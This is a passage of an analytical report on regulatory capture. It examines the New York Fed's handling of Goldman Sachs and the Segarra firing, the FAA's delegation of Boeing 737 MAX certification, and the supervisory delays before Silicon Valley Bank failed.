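Michael Silva led the team at Goldman. He had been chief of staff to the previous president of the New York Fed and one of the eight officials on Beim's review, but he had never worked as an examiner.

Segarra concluded that Goldman had no policy that met the guidance. A Goldman executive told examiners in December 2011 that "there is no one policy per se", and another later said the firm had no definition of a conflict of interest. Two divisions sent policies dated December, a month after the date she was assessing. Segarra and another examiner say compliance specialists from the examination teams at other banks agreed with her in spring 2012.

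In May a colleague pointed out that Goldman's published code of conduct had a section on conflicts of interest. Silva emailed Segarra that this surprised him, given her "repeated and adamant assertions" that no written policy existed. Two compliance experts who had worked as bank examiners told ProPublica that the code fell short of the guidance. So although Goldman did have something in writing, as Silva said, Segarra was probably right that it was not enough.

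According to the Second Circuit's 2015 appeal ruling in her later lawsuit, *Segarra v. Federal Reserve Bank of N.Y.*, Silva and his deputy pressed her on 15 May to change the finding. Silva asked why they could not say that Goldman had "basic pieces of a policy" and had to improve it dramatically. Segarra refused, but said her superiors could overrule her once she had submitted the finding. Silva dismissed her on 23 May, saying the New York Fed had lost confidence in her ability not to substitute her own judgement "for everyone else's".

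### What the recordings show

Segarra had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings and conversations. ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published excerpts in September 2014. In a statement the same day, the New York Fed (2014) rejected the allegations about its supervision and said it had dismissed her purely for poor performance. It added that she had worked there for less than seven months, had no earlier experience as an examiner and had demanded $7 million to settle her complaint.

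The recordings partly support the complaints about her manner. She sometimes interrupted people, including her bosses, and Kim told her that colleagues thought she had "sharper elbows". But Kim also advised her to be less "conclusory" and to say "definitely" only when the group agreed, which is the kind of consensus Beim had warned against.

The recordings also show that Silva pressed Segarra to change her finding before she submitted it. He told her, "I'm going to lose this entire case," and said that the New York Fed's lawyers had decided Goldman did have a policy. He may have wanted to spare Goldman, or feared that an overstated finding would discredit a criticism he wanted to make. The second explanation fits his words better, because the wording he proposed still criticized Goldman. Nobody at Goldman asks for a softer finding in the published excerpts, so the excerpts do not establish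 capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard.

The excerpts about a deal between Goldman and the Spanish bank Santander are better evidence of timidity. In January 2012 Goldman agreed to hold some of the shares Santander owned in its Brazilian subsidiary for a few years, for a fee that Silva put at $40 million. This reduced the capital Santander needed and helped it announce that it had met a new European requirement six months early. Silva called the deal "legal but shady". He told Segarra that the New York Fed's general counsel had "reined me in" because the counsel did not want the New York Fed to claim powers it lacked.

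Segarra found a clause that seemed to require Goldman to obtain a "no objection" from the New York Fed. When the examiners met Goldman, an executive said the clause was only for Goldman's benefit, and the examiners moved on. Afterwards, one examiner suggested assuring Goldman that their questions were not necessarily a criticism. Segarra later pointed out that Goldman might have skipped the anti-money-laundering checks that Federal Reserve guidance called for, but her colleagues ignored her. They discussed sending a letter that expressed concern without requiring anything, but it is unclear whether they sent it.

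The New York Fed may have let the deal proceed because it lacked the legal power to block it, but that does not explain why the examiners failed to press the two points that might have given them firmer grounds to act.

Some critics claimed more than the recordings support. At a Senate hearing that November, Elizabeth Warren told Dudley, "When Goldman was unhappy, you told the lead Fed investigator to back off" (Legal News, 2014). ProPublica reported that the general counsel restrained Silva over a question of legal authority, and it did not mention a complaint from Goldman. Dudley denied that the recordings showed supervision was failing.

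Segarra had sued the New York Fed and three of her colleagues in October 2013 under a law that protects bank examiners who report a possible breach of "any law or regulation". The district judge dismissed the case because SR 08-08 was only advisory (Abrams, 2014, *Segarra v. Federal Reserve Bank*). The judge expressed no view on whether Goldman had followed the guidance, according to Steptoe's *Judge Abrams Dismisses Whistleblower Suit Against New York Fed*. The appeals court upheld the dismissal in September 2015, so no court decided why the New York Fed had fired her.

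The ruling matters to other examiners because much of supervision relies on guidance. Even the Federal Reserve's authority to issue supervisory findings comes from practice set out in letters like SR 08-08. An examiner fired for reporting that a bank ignored such a letter would need another ground for protection, such as having reported gross mismanagement, which the law also covers.

### The safeguards and how well they worked

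*Testimony on Improving Financial Institution Supervision* (Dudley, 2014) lists the New York Fed's precautions against capture, several of which it adopted in response to Beim. The New York Fed requires examiners to move to another bank after three to five years. Eisenbach and colleagues found that team leaders at the largest firms have stayed an average of only 2.3 years since 2000, which leaves little time to learn how a huge bank works. Economists have since tested the effects of rotation statistically.

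The New York Fed also began moving its teams out of the banks, partly to make them more independent and partly because they could now read the banks' systems remotely. Team members at the largest firms spent about 55 percent of their hours on site in 2014, down from about 90 percent over the previous decade.

Other changes brought examiners closer to the banks. The share of risk specialists who spent most of their time on a single firm rose from less than 5 percent before a reorganisation in 2011 to more than 30 percent afterwards. Team leaders also began meeting executives and directors more often. The New York Fed wanted its staff to understand the banks better, and it accepted the increased contact that this required.

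Dudley thought the system-wide committee was an important safeguard because no single person or regional Reserve Bank could make a major decision alone. The New York Fed had only three of the 16 seats on the body that oversees it. Beim thought this centralisation was a mistake and wanted junior officers to have more authority. A distant committee is harder for one bank to win over, but it also adds another layer of review, which Beim had blamed for weakening findings.

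The New York Fed has an ethics office, a hotline and an internal ombudsman for staff who disagree with their managers. Beim had suggested that annual appraisals rate "willingness to contradict me". Dudley told senators that appraisals now covered how far examiners engaged with colleagues and shared their insights, a much milder test. Teams must also write down their reasons for each bank's annual rating. But if a manager persuades an examiner to drop a finding beforehand, as Silva tried to do with Segarra, the written reasons may not include it.

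The rules on later employment were narrow. Beim described a one-year ban on senior examiners taking paid work at a bank they had examined. He wanted Congress to impose a three-year ban on all regulators working in the industry they had regulated. Silva left in 2013 for GE Capital, which was on the New York Fed's list of supervised firms by 2014. A ban limited to Goldman would not have stopped him. Beim suspected that the prospect of such a job had affected how Silva treated banks, but the published recordings do not confirm this.

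GAO's *Large Bank Supervision* (2017) later reviewed the precautions at both agencies and found that the Federal Reserve Board had not finished its framework for managing risks across the organisation. This gap may have limited the Board's ability to address the risk of capture when supervising the largest banks.

The GAO's review of the OCC, published in February 2019, was more critical. It found that the OCC's policies did too little to stop banks from influencing its staff through financial or other benefits, which "increases the risk of regulatory capture", as quoted in CU Times' *OCC Lacks Policies to Avoid Regulatory Capture, GAO Says* (2019). The GAO made nine recommendations, of which the OCC appeared to accept one and reject five, according to Reg Report's *Over objections by bank regulator, GAO makes nine recommendations* (2019). The GAO assessed whether the OCC's policies were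 suitable, and an agency with poor policies can still employ tough examiners. Examiners can also be too lenient under good policies. Slow, consensus-bound decisions were again a problem in the supervision of Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in 2023.

### Australia moves supervisors in

Australia began placing supervisory staff inside its largest banks while the New York Fed was moving its examiners out. In 2018 a public inquiry into misconduct by financial firms criticised the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) for negotiating with banks when it could have taken them to court. That October ASIC began sending staff to work inside the four largest banks and AMP, a wealth manager, under a programme called close and continuous monitoring.

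More time inside a bank could help ASIC find misconduct sooner, but the inquiry mainly criticised how ASIC responded to misconduct after finding it. The inquiry's final report, in February 2019, recommended that ASIC separate its enforcement staff as much as possible from staff who had other dealings with the firms. People who did not see a bank's managers every week would then decide whether to sue it. ASIC suspended the programme in March 2020 because of the pandemic, after less than 18 months.

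## The Boeing 737 MAX and certification work done by Boeing's own staff

Bank examiners and resident inspectors work for the government even when they are stationed inside a firm. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), by contrast, lets a manufacturer's own employees do much of the checking before the agency approves a new aircraft. Boeing employees did most of this work for the 737 MAX, which the FAA approved in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed less than five months apart in 2018 and 2019, killing all 346 people on board. Flight-control software called MCAS contributed to both crashes, and few people at the FAA understood it when the agency approved the aircraft.

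### How Boeing employees came to act for the FAA

An airliner needs two kinds of approval. A type certificate confirms that the design meets the FAA's safety rules. An airworthiness certificate confirms, at the end of production, that an individual aircraft is safe to fly. Federal law lets the FAA delegate the tests and inspections needed for either certificate to qualified private persons.

Delegation is about a century old, according to the *Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report* (2021) by Democratic staff of the Senate Commerce Committee. The FAA used to authorise individual engineers at a manufacturer and supervise them directly. In 2004 it proposed the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which authorises the company itself. The company sets up a unit of its employees to act for the FAA, and the agency mostly oversees how the unit works instead of supervising each engineer.

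A unit member reviews the evidence that part of a design complies with a rule and, if satisfied, approves it on the FAA's behalf. The FAA can keep any decision for its own engineers. But unit members stay on the company's payroll and often also have ordinary company duties. Some may even decide details of a design that they must then approve. Economists have studied a similar conflict in experiments on auditors paid by the firms they audit.

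Manufacturers wanted more delegation because waiting for FAA engineers delayed their products, and the FAA wanted to save its limited staff for the most important work. In 2012 Congress told the agency to streamline certification, and an industry advisory group that the FAA formed that year promoted further delegation. By 2015 the FAA and the industry had set targets for delegation. In October 2018, weeks before the first MAX crash, Congress required the FAA to delegate every function listed in a unit's approved manual, unless an inspection or investigation gave the agency a safety reason to withhold one.

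Boeing's unit had about 1,500 members. Gates (2021) reported in *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform* that the FAA office overseeing them had 47 staff, of whom 25 were engineers or technical project managers. That is about 60 unit members for each engineer or project manager. The office also had to make the decisions that the FAA had not delegated.

### How MCAS went through certification

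The MAX was the latest version of a design that the FAA first certified in 1967. Its engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and sat in a different position, which made the nose tend to pitch up in some manoeuvres. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) countered this by automatically moving the horizontal stabilizer, a surface at the tail, to push the nose down. It relied on only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the wings meet the air.

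Boeing applied to amend the 737's existing type certificate, so the review focused on what had changed. The FAA relied on Boeing to identify which changes were significant, and Boeing did not identify MCAS as one of them.

Boeing had a financial reason to play down MCAS. According to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report for the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee, Boeing's contract with Southwest Airlines included a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous 737. Southwest had 200 MAX aircraft on order and options on another 191, so the requirement could have cost Boeing between $200 million and almost $400 million.

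In November 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator, and called the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots will respond within four seconds. At least six internal Boeing documents later recorded the test, and at least four members of the ODA unit knew about it. The House committee found no evidence that anyone told the FAA. Boeing said that no rule required it to share the documents.

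In June 2013 Boeing staff agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an older system called Speed Trim. According to the minutes of their meeting, presenting it as new could mean "a greater certification and training impact". A unit member, who was supposed to represent the FAA, agreed with the plan.

At that stage Boeing intended MCAS for tight turns at high speed, which airline pilots rarely make. In March 2016 it extended the software to low speeds to improve the aircraft's behaviour near a stall. MCAS could now move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, compared with 0.6 degrees in the original design. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by experts from the United States and nine foreign aviation authorities, describes a change from "a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive system". Boeing did not repeat its analysis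 of possible failures after the change.

Hours after Boeing's managers approved a stronger version of MCAS, the company asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the operations manual for pilots, and the FAA agreed. The officials who agreed did not learn about the stronger version until after the first crash. The House committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request. Because the manual left out MCAS, the FAA board that decided what training pilots needed was not fully aware of it.

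Other people at the FAA knew about the change, including the agency's test pilots, who flew the MAX in the summer of 2016. Boeing also mentioned it in briefings to various FAA staff but played down its importance. The engineers and training specialists who needed the information did not get a full account of it. The NRC had a similar problem at Davis-Besse, where headquarters did not consult the inspectors at the plant.

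In June 2016, after MCAS had worked against a pilot during a test flight, a member of Boeing's certification unit asked what would happen if a faulty sensor triggered the system. Boeing colleagues dismissed the concern, and the unit member did not take it to the FAA. The FAA was not in a position to raise the concern itself, because it had delegated a high percentage of the MAX approvals to Boeing's unit. The Joint Authorities Technical Review also concluded that the agency knew too little about MCAS to assess the certification work Boeing proposed.

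### The two crashes

On 29 October 2018 Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had triggered MCAS, which pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots tried to raise it. The day before, another crew had faced the same fault in the same aircraft. A third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit told them to cut the electrical power to the stabilizer. They landed safely, but their entry in the maintenance log did not mention cutting the power.

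On 7 November the FAA ordered airlines to give MAX pilots instructions for a stabilizer that moves uncontrollably. The order did not mention MCAS. An FAA analysis that December estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

FAA staff began asking Boeing detailed questions about MCAS in January 2019. Their draft report found that an independent reviewer could not have fully understood the system from Boeing's safety assessment. The draft was still with FAA managers on 10 March 2019, when Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people. A false sensor reading had again triggered MCAS. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

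After the first crash, the FAA knew that one bad sensor could cause MCAS to push the nose down, and it could have grounded the aircraft. Ignorance and weak powers therefore do not explain this last delay well. The FAA's best defence is that pilots could handle the fault if they followed the instructions, as the crew on the day before the crash had done. But that crew had a third pilot to help, and the FAA apparently still did not know how long Boeing's test pilot had taken to react.

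### The evidence that the FAA deferred to Boeing

The House committee's report blames the crashes partly on "regulatory capture" at the FAA. Several FAA officials said managers had overruled the agency's own specialists at Boeing's request, including in a dispute over lightning protection on Boeing's 787. In a draft survey from February 2020, 49 percent of the FAA safety employees who responded did not believe the agency would address safety concerns, and 43 percent thought it delegated too much.

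The Senate Commerce Committee staff describe an earlier dispute in which the specialist turned out to be right. According to Michael Collins, a former FAA engineer, a colleague warned managers that the 787's lithium-ion battery could start an uncontrolled fire unless it had a fireproof enclosure. The FAA certified the aircraft without one. The FAA grounded the 787 for more than three months after two battery failures in 2013, and the eventual fix included a steel enclosure like the one Collins's colleague had proposed.

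Some other evidence is more ambiguous. The FAA let Boeing leave out a modern system that helps pilots decide which of several warnings to deal with first, partly because installing it would have been expensive. But the rules allowed an exception where a newer requirement was impractical for an older design, so the FAA may simply have been applying a generous rule as usual.

The evidence about Boeing's unit is firmer because some of it came from Boeing. In a company survey in November 2016, 39 percent of the unit members who responded said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The House committee documented four instances in which unit members failed to represent the FAA's interests, though it acknowledged that not all of them broke FAA rules.

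One instance involved an alert that should have told pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. In August 2017, Boeing discovered that the alert did not work on more than 80 percent of MAX aircraft. A unit member agreed to postpone the repair until 2020, and Boeing did not acknowledge the fault until after the Lion Air crash. By then it had delivered about 200 MAX aircraft without a working alert. The FAA's acting administrator said that safety rules did not require the alert, but that once it was part of the approved design, every aircraft needed a working one. As far as the committee knew in September 2020, the FAA had taken no action against Boeing over the fault. This is the clearest example of forbearance in the case, because the FAA had stated the requirement and the breach was not in dispute.

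Richard Kucera, who led part of the ODA unit at the engine maker GE Aviation, described a similar problem to Senate staff. He said that he had found 20 to 30 discrepancies in a new engine, and that the company then threatened to fire him. He also said that GE later wanted to make him responsible for getting another engine through the same inspections he carried out for the FAA.

Democratic staff wrote the House report for the committee's majority, and its use of the word "capture" is a political judgement as well as a finding. But the underlying complaints did not come only from Democrats. In December 2020 the Senate Commerce Committee, then chaired by Republican Roger Wicker, published its own investigation, which drew on whistleblowers and found that Boeing had improperly influenced FAA simulator tests of pilots' reaction times while the agency was deciding whether the MAX could fly again.

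### The case for delegation

The FAA maintained that its system was not broken, and both the agency and Boeing suggested that the MAX's certification had complied with the rules. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (OIG) agreed that they had followed the established process. The House committee concluded that the rules needed repair because an aircraft could comply with them and still crash twice.

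Most aviation authorities delegate work to industry, which gives them access to far more expertise than they could employ. If the FAA did all the certification work on Boeing's aircraft itself, it would need many hundreds more engineers and would have to compete with manufacturers to hire them. The Joint Authorities Technical Review accepted extensive delegation as long as the regulator stays involved and supervises it properly.

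Aviation also had a very good safety record, which some supporters of similar oversight for AI cite. The review put the five-year worldwide average at one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights. One passenger had died on a US airline in more than ten years. According to the Senate staff, the death rate in US commercial aviation fell by 95 percent in the two decades before 2018.

This record supports delegation in general better than it supports the ODA system. Most aircraft flying in those years had designs that the FAA approved under the older system, when it supervised individual engineers more closely. The FAA certified both the 787 and the MAX after moving to oversight of whole organisations, and later grounded both. Two aircraft are too few to prove that the new system caused the problems, but fatal crashes are so rare that worse certification could take years to show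 up in accident figures.

It is also unclear how much a new type certificate would have helped. An expert committee appointed by the transportation secretary asked a wide range of people in the industry, and all of them said a new certificate would not have made the MAX safer. A Boeing engineer who had worked on the aircraft called that conclusion "utterly incorrect", because an amended certificate let Boeing avoid many newer safety rules.

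### Concealment, lost expertise and deference

Concealment by Boeing, a lack of expertise at the FAA and deference by FAA managers had different causes, and correcting one would not necessarily have corrected the others. Accounts of the MAX often treat all three as one failure.

The evidence of concealment is strong. In January 2021 Boeing settled a criminal fraud charge by admitting that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, mostly to airlines and victims' families. A jury acquitted its former chief technical pilot of fraud the following year. But Boeing's managers also misunderstood the system. The chief engineer of the MAX programme told House staff that when he approved the stronger version of MCAS, he did not know that it relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly or that a test pilot had taken more than 10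 seconds to respond. Even if he had been fully honest, he could not have disclosed these facts, which were the most dangerous.

With more expertise, the FAA might have discovered those facts by asking. It had the right to demand Boeing's analysis, but the House committee found that it did not ask enough questions. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that some engineers in the FAA's Boeing office had little knowledge of key technical aspects of the MAX, and that the agency had very few specialists in how people interact with machines. Delegation probably made this worse over time by giving the FAA's engineers less practice at certification work. This information dependence would have left the FAA vulnerable even if all its managers had been tough on Boeing.

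The best-documented examples of deference concern parts of Boeing's aircraft other than MCAS. The House committee's main findings include no case of a manager overruling an FAA specialist who objected to MCAS. Such a case would be surprising, because FAA engineers did not fully understand the system until after the Lion Air crash. Deference may still have contributed indirectly. Managers who wanted to please manufacturers had a reason to delegate more, and specialists who expected their bosses to overrule them had less reason to look for problems.

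The case for capture is therefore weaker for MCAS, by Carpenter and Moss's standard, than the House report implies. Boeing acted deliberately, but misleading a regulator does not by itself amount to capturing it. The industry's long campaign for wider delegation is better evidence of influence. Part of that campaign succeeded in Congress, which made it harder for the FAA to take back delegated work.

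### The 2020 reform law

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act became law on 27 December 2020, with support from both parties. It requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA and extends whistleblower protection to employees of manufacturers and their suppliers. Under the act, the FAA may not delegate work on a safety-critical design feature until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will behave. The act also required the FAA to review whether it had enough engineers.

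The law partly reversed the move to organisation-wide delegation. The FAA must now approve each member of an ODA unit and assign its own safety advisers to supervise and talk to them. It can also impose larger fines on companies that pressure unit members. Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight* reports that Boeing had settled two earlier cases involving such pressure for $1.21 million, a trivial sum for a company of its size. The FAA must also survey its staff every year about the agency's safety culture to monitor its own managers.

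The FAA was slow to carry out the law. It missed the September 2021 deadline for the staffing review and had not held the first annual survey by that November. Pressure inside Boeing's unit also continued. When the FAA investigated between May and July 2021, 35 percent of respondents voiced concerns about undue influence, though this figure is rough because the agency interviewed only 32 people. In February 2024 an expert panel created by the law reported that Boeing had since made its unit more independent, but that managers could still retaliate against members, for example through their pay.

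The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General made 14 recommendations after the crashes and lists two as still open. One of the two is to update the rule that lets manufacturers certify a new version of an old design mainly by examining what has changed.

### The door plug and the return of delegated authority

On 5 January 2024 a panel that filled an unused doorway blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Nobody died. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed the panel for a repair and not replaced the four bolts that secured it. The design was sound, so closer attention to certification would not have prevented the accident.

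Ending delegation had not prevented the accident either. The FAA (2025) dates Boeing's loss of authority to issue airworthiness certificates to 2019 for the MAX and 2022 for the 787, although Claims Journal's *FAA Letting Boeing Resume Clearing 737, 787 Jets to Fly* (2026) links it to this accident. FAA inspectors had therefore been responsible for the final approval of new MAX aircraft for more than four years when the accident happened. By the time of that approval, interior panels cover much of the structure, and an inspector cannot see whether every bolt is there.

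In June 2024 the FAA's administrator, Michael Whitaker, told senators that the agency had been "too hands-off" before the accident, relying too much on auditing paperwork and too little on inspecting the work itself. The FAA sent more inspectors to Boeing's factories and limited production of the MAX to 38 aircraft a month. It later raised the limit in steps, to 47 a month by the summer of 2026 (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*).

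The FAA renewed Boeing's ODA for three years from 1 June 2025. From 29 September it let Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for some MAX and 787 aircraft, with Boeing and FAA inspectors alternating weeks. In July 2026 the FAA (2026) announced that both groups of inspectors had made comparable findings over eight months, and on 20 July it let Boeing resume issuing the certificates for all new MAX and 787 aircraft.

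Alternating weeks with Boeing's inspectors let the FAA compare their results directly with its own, which regulators can seldom do when deciding how far to trust a firm's own checks. But Boeing's inspectors knew about the comparison and may become less strict now that it is over. The FAA argues that its inspectors can now spend more time on earlier stages of production, where they are more likely to catch a fault like the missing bolts.

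Boeing now issues certificates for finished aircraft, but the failure to understand MCAS arose during design approval. The FAA has kept more of the design approval work. In August 2026 it certified a smaller version, the MAX 7, after almost a decade. The FAA (2026) said it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments and human factors.

The reform law barred the FAA from certifying an airliner without a modern crew-alerting system after December 2022. The MAX 7 and the larger MAX 10 were going to miss that deadline, so Congress exempted them that month on condition that Boeing improve the warnings on the whole MAX fleet. The FAA certified the MAX 10 in October 2026, which brought those requirements into effect (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*).

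## Silicon Valley Bank, where problems were found but not fixed

When Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) failed on 10 March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks, according to the *Executive Summary* of the Federal Reserve's own review. Unlike the FAA, which approved the 737 MAX without understanding MCAS, SVB's supervisors had identified problems and told the bank in writing that its risk management, its plans for a cash shortage and its interest-rate forecasts were inadequate. They were still drafting an enforcement action when depositors rushed to withdraw their money.

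### How the bank failed

SVB served technology companies and the venture capital firms that finance them. Investors put large sums into these companies while interest rates were low, and the companies deposited much of the money at SVB. The bank's assets grew from about $50 billion at the start of 2018 to more than $200 billion by the end of 2021. SVB put most of the new money into government bonds and mortgage-backed securities, many of which had more than five years left until maturity.

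Borrowers were almost certain to repay these bonds, but the bonds lost value when interest rates rose in 2022, as thrifts' mortgages had around 1980. SVB classified most of its bonds as "held to maturity", so it did not have to deduct the losses on them from its capital unless it sold them. The Federal Reserve OIG's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) puts the unrecorded losses at $15.2 billion at the end of 2022, when the bank's capital was $15.5 billion. Because reported capital left out these losses, it never fell to the levels at which US law requires supervisors to act.

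A bank can wait for its bonds to mature as long as depositors leave their money there. About 94 percent of SVB's deposits were above the federal insurance limit of $250,000 per customer, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. On 8 March 2023, SVB announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed to raise more capital. Customers withdrew about $42 billion the next day and asked for another $100 billion the morning after, a total of about 85 percent of all deposits. By comparison, Washington Mutual, which failed in 2008, lost $19 billion of deposits over 16 days. California's banking regulator closed SVB on 10 March, and in May the FDIC estimated the cost to its insurance fund at $16.1 billion.

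### The steps from a finding to an enforcement action

The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco (the San Francisco Fed) supervised SVB jointly with the California regulator, under authority delegated by the Federal Reserve Board. An examiner who notices a weakness can mention it to managers or put it in a written advisory. The next step up is a supervisory finding, which can be ordinary or urgent.

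Ratings are the next step up from findings. Examiners score a bank from 1 (strong) to 5 (critically deficient) overall and on each part of CAMELS, which stands for capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. A score of 3 or worse is less than satisfactory. The parent company of a large bank receives separate ratings for capital, liquidity and governance. The Federal Reserve explains that in 2022 a "deficient" rating on any of these three created a presumption that supervisors would take enforcement action. The mildest such action is a memorandum of understanding, an informal agreement on what the bank must fix, and the next step is a formal order.

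SVB's problems got stuck at different steps.

| Problem | Main finding | Lower rating | Enforcement action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information technology | February 2021 | Considered in early 2021, then dropped | Planned in early 2021, then dropped; added to a later draft |
| Liquidity | November 2021 | August 2022, but only from strong to satisfactory | Still in draft when the bank failed |
| Governance and risk management | May 2022 | August 2022, to less than satisfactory | Still in draft when the bank failed |
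| Interest-rate risk | November 2022 | Planned for early 2023 | Not among the subjects of the draft |

### What supervisors knew, and when

Until 2021 the Fed supervised SVB under its programme for regional banks, those with assets between $10 billion and $100 billion. Every year from 2017 to 2021, examiners rated the bank's management satisfactory and its liquidity strong. In March 2019 they nonetheless wrote that SVB depended on deposits that venture capital and private equity firms could withdraw at short notice. They issued a finding about liquidity but kept the rating at strong because the bank had plenty of cash and other sources of funds.

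Examiners also knew about the interest-rate risk. SVB had set a limit on how far a change in rates could reduce the value of its assets minus its debts, and it had exceeded that limit on and off since 2017. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* (SVBFG was the bank's parent company) reports that the breaches were evident in the examinations of 2020, 2021 and 2022. Examiners noted related weaknesses, such as poor testing of the bank's forecasts, but communicated them only in advisories and conversation, if at all. In April 2022 SVB dealt with a breach by assuming in its model that depositors would stay longer, which lowered the calculated risk without changing the bonds the bank held.

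Examiners first attempted enforcement over information technology. In February 2021 they issued three urgent findings and told SVB that they were pursuing an enforcement action. They also considered lowering the management rating. After discussions with officials in Washington and the California regulator, they decided to monitor the bank's progress instead.

Later that year SVB moved into the Fed's programme for large banks, and a new team began examining its liquidity. In November 2021 the team issued six findings, two of them urgent. SVB's stress test, which estimates how much cash a bank would need in a crisis, compared its depositors with those of unsuitable peers. The bank's plan for raising emergency cash relied on unrealistic assumptions, and SVB had not tested its funding sources properly. These were the weaknesses that mattered most in March 2023.

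The team considered rating the company's governance deficient that autumn. But the previous team had rated it satisfactory only months before, and officials in San Francisco and Washington thought they needed more support for a downgrade. Washington staff therefore granted a waiver that delayed the ratings by six months.

The delay came at a bad time. At the end of 2021, SVB's unrealised losses on all its bonds were only about $1.6 billion, so it could have sold many of them at little loss. A year later the losses were $17.7 billion. An earlier downgrade might not have persuaded SVB to sell, because supervisors did not yet regard its interest-rate risk as serious, but it would have given the bank more time to arrange emergency funding.

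The examination that followed the waiver produced three urgent findings in May 2022, about the board of directors, risk management and internal audit. On 17 August supervisors lowered the bank's ratings for the first time since at least 2017. Its overall and management scores fell to 3. Its liquidity score fell only to 2, and supervisors described its liquid assets in their letter as a sufficient buffer.

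By then SVB was failing its own stress tests. From July 2022 a federal rule required the bank to hold enough liquid assets to survive 30 days of stress, and at the end of August it was about $18 billion short. SVB called the shortfall "operational", blaming its limited arrangements for turning bonds into cash, and supervisors used the same word. The Fed's later review concluded that the shortfall broke the rule and should have led to an urgent finding. In October SVB changed its stress-test assumptions, which cut the liquidity it needed by about $13 billion. Supervisors knew about the change but planned to assess it in a horizontal examination the following year.

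If supervisors believed the bank's description, this was a misjudgement, not forbearance. A clearer example of forbearance came after the chief risk officer left in April 2022. The same federal rules required SVB to have one, but the post stayed empty until December. Supervisors discussed the breach with Washington and chose not to cite it because the bank was looking for a replacement. That was defensible, since a committee of senior risk officers did the job in the meantime and a citation would probably not have helped the bank find a candidate sooner.

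Staff elsewhere in the Fed saw the danger from interest rates before the supervisory team acted on it. In June 2022 a surveillance team in Washington identified SVB's parent as one of the companies with the largest unrealised bond losses, and warned that such companies might have to sell the bonds at a loss if depositors withdrew their money. The supervisory team had already discussed examining interest-rate risk, but postponed the examination to the third quarter of 2023 to make room for work on governance and liquidity.

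On 11 October 2022, examiners were still proposing to rate SVB's sensitivity to market risk as satisfactory. The bank then told them that its interest income would fall, although its model had predicted that higher interest rates would increase it. On 1 November the examiners proposed a downgrade, and two weeks later they issued a finding that the model was unreliable. They planned to announce the new rating in early 2023. That February, staff told the Fed's governors that SVB's unrealised losses had equalled 110 percent of its capital the previous autumn.

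Meanwhile, officials were drafting the memorandum of understanding they had planned in August. Two divisions in Washington had to contribute, as did the San Francisco Fed and the California regulator, and the work slowed further while they considered whether upcoming examinations would add anything. The bank failed after about seven months of drafting, just before the memorandum was to go back to California for another review.

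### How the Fed and its inspector general explained the delay

Seven weeks after the failure, the Fed published a review compiled by Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision. Fortune (2023) described it as highly critical of the Fed itself. The review concluded that supervision of SVB had been "too deliberative", and that officials kept gathering evidence while they tried to reach a consensus. The San Francisco Fed had the authority to set ratings, but in practice it sought agreement from Washington staff. Those staff also graded the San Francisco Fed's performance every year, which gave its supervisors another reason not to disagree with them. Beim had found a similar dependence on consensus at the New York Fed in 2009.

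The new team inherited a satisfactory rating, which made a downgrade harder to justify. But the six liquidity findings were about failures to meet guidance that applied to banks of every size, so SVB had probably had most of these faults for some time. Officials treated the recent rating as evidence about the bank, when it should have made them doubt the earlier examinations.

The new team also started late. SVB's assets first exceeded $100 billion in December 2020, but the team was not fully staffed until August 2022. Officials had been reluctant to prepare earlier because they did not want to appear to apply large-bank standards before SVB legally had to meet them.

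The Federal Reserve's Office of Inspector General (OIG) published a separate investigation in September 2023. The first of its three findings was that regional supervision had not adapted as SVB grew. Supervisors planned their work with a model that some Fed officials said had been designed for banks with less than $10 billion in assets. For 2020, the model recommended 2,880 hours on SVB's loans and 50 on its liquidity. Examiners spent more time on the bank than the model recommended, but their total hours fell in 2019 and again in 2020. The Fed also cancelled five examinations of SVB during the pandemic because it considered the bank low risk.

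The other two findings concerned the poorly planned handover between teams and the failure to examine closely how rising rates were affecting SVB's bonds. The OIG also identified several points when supervisors should have lowered ratings or acted more firmly, though it acknowledged that it had the benefit of hindsight.

### Looser rules or too much attention to process

Barr's review partly blamed policy. In 2018 Congress raised the size at which a bank automatically faced stricter standards, and the Fed raised its own threshold for large-bank supervision from $50 billion to $100 billion. This meant SVB got a larger and more experienced supervisory team at least three years later than it otherwise would have.

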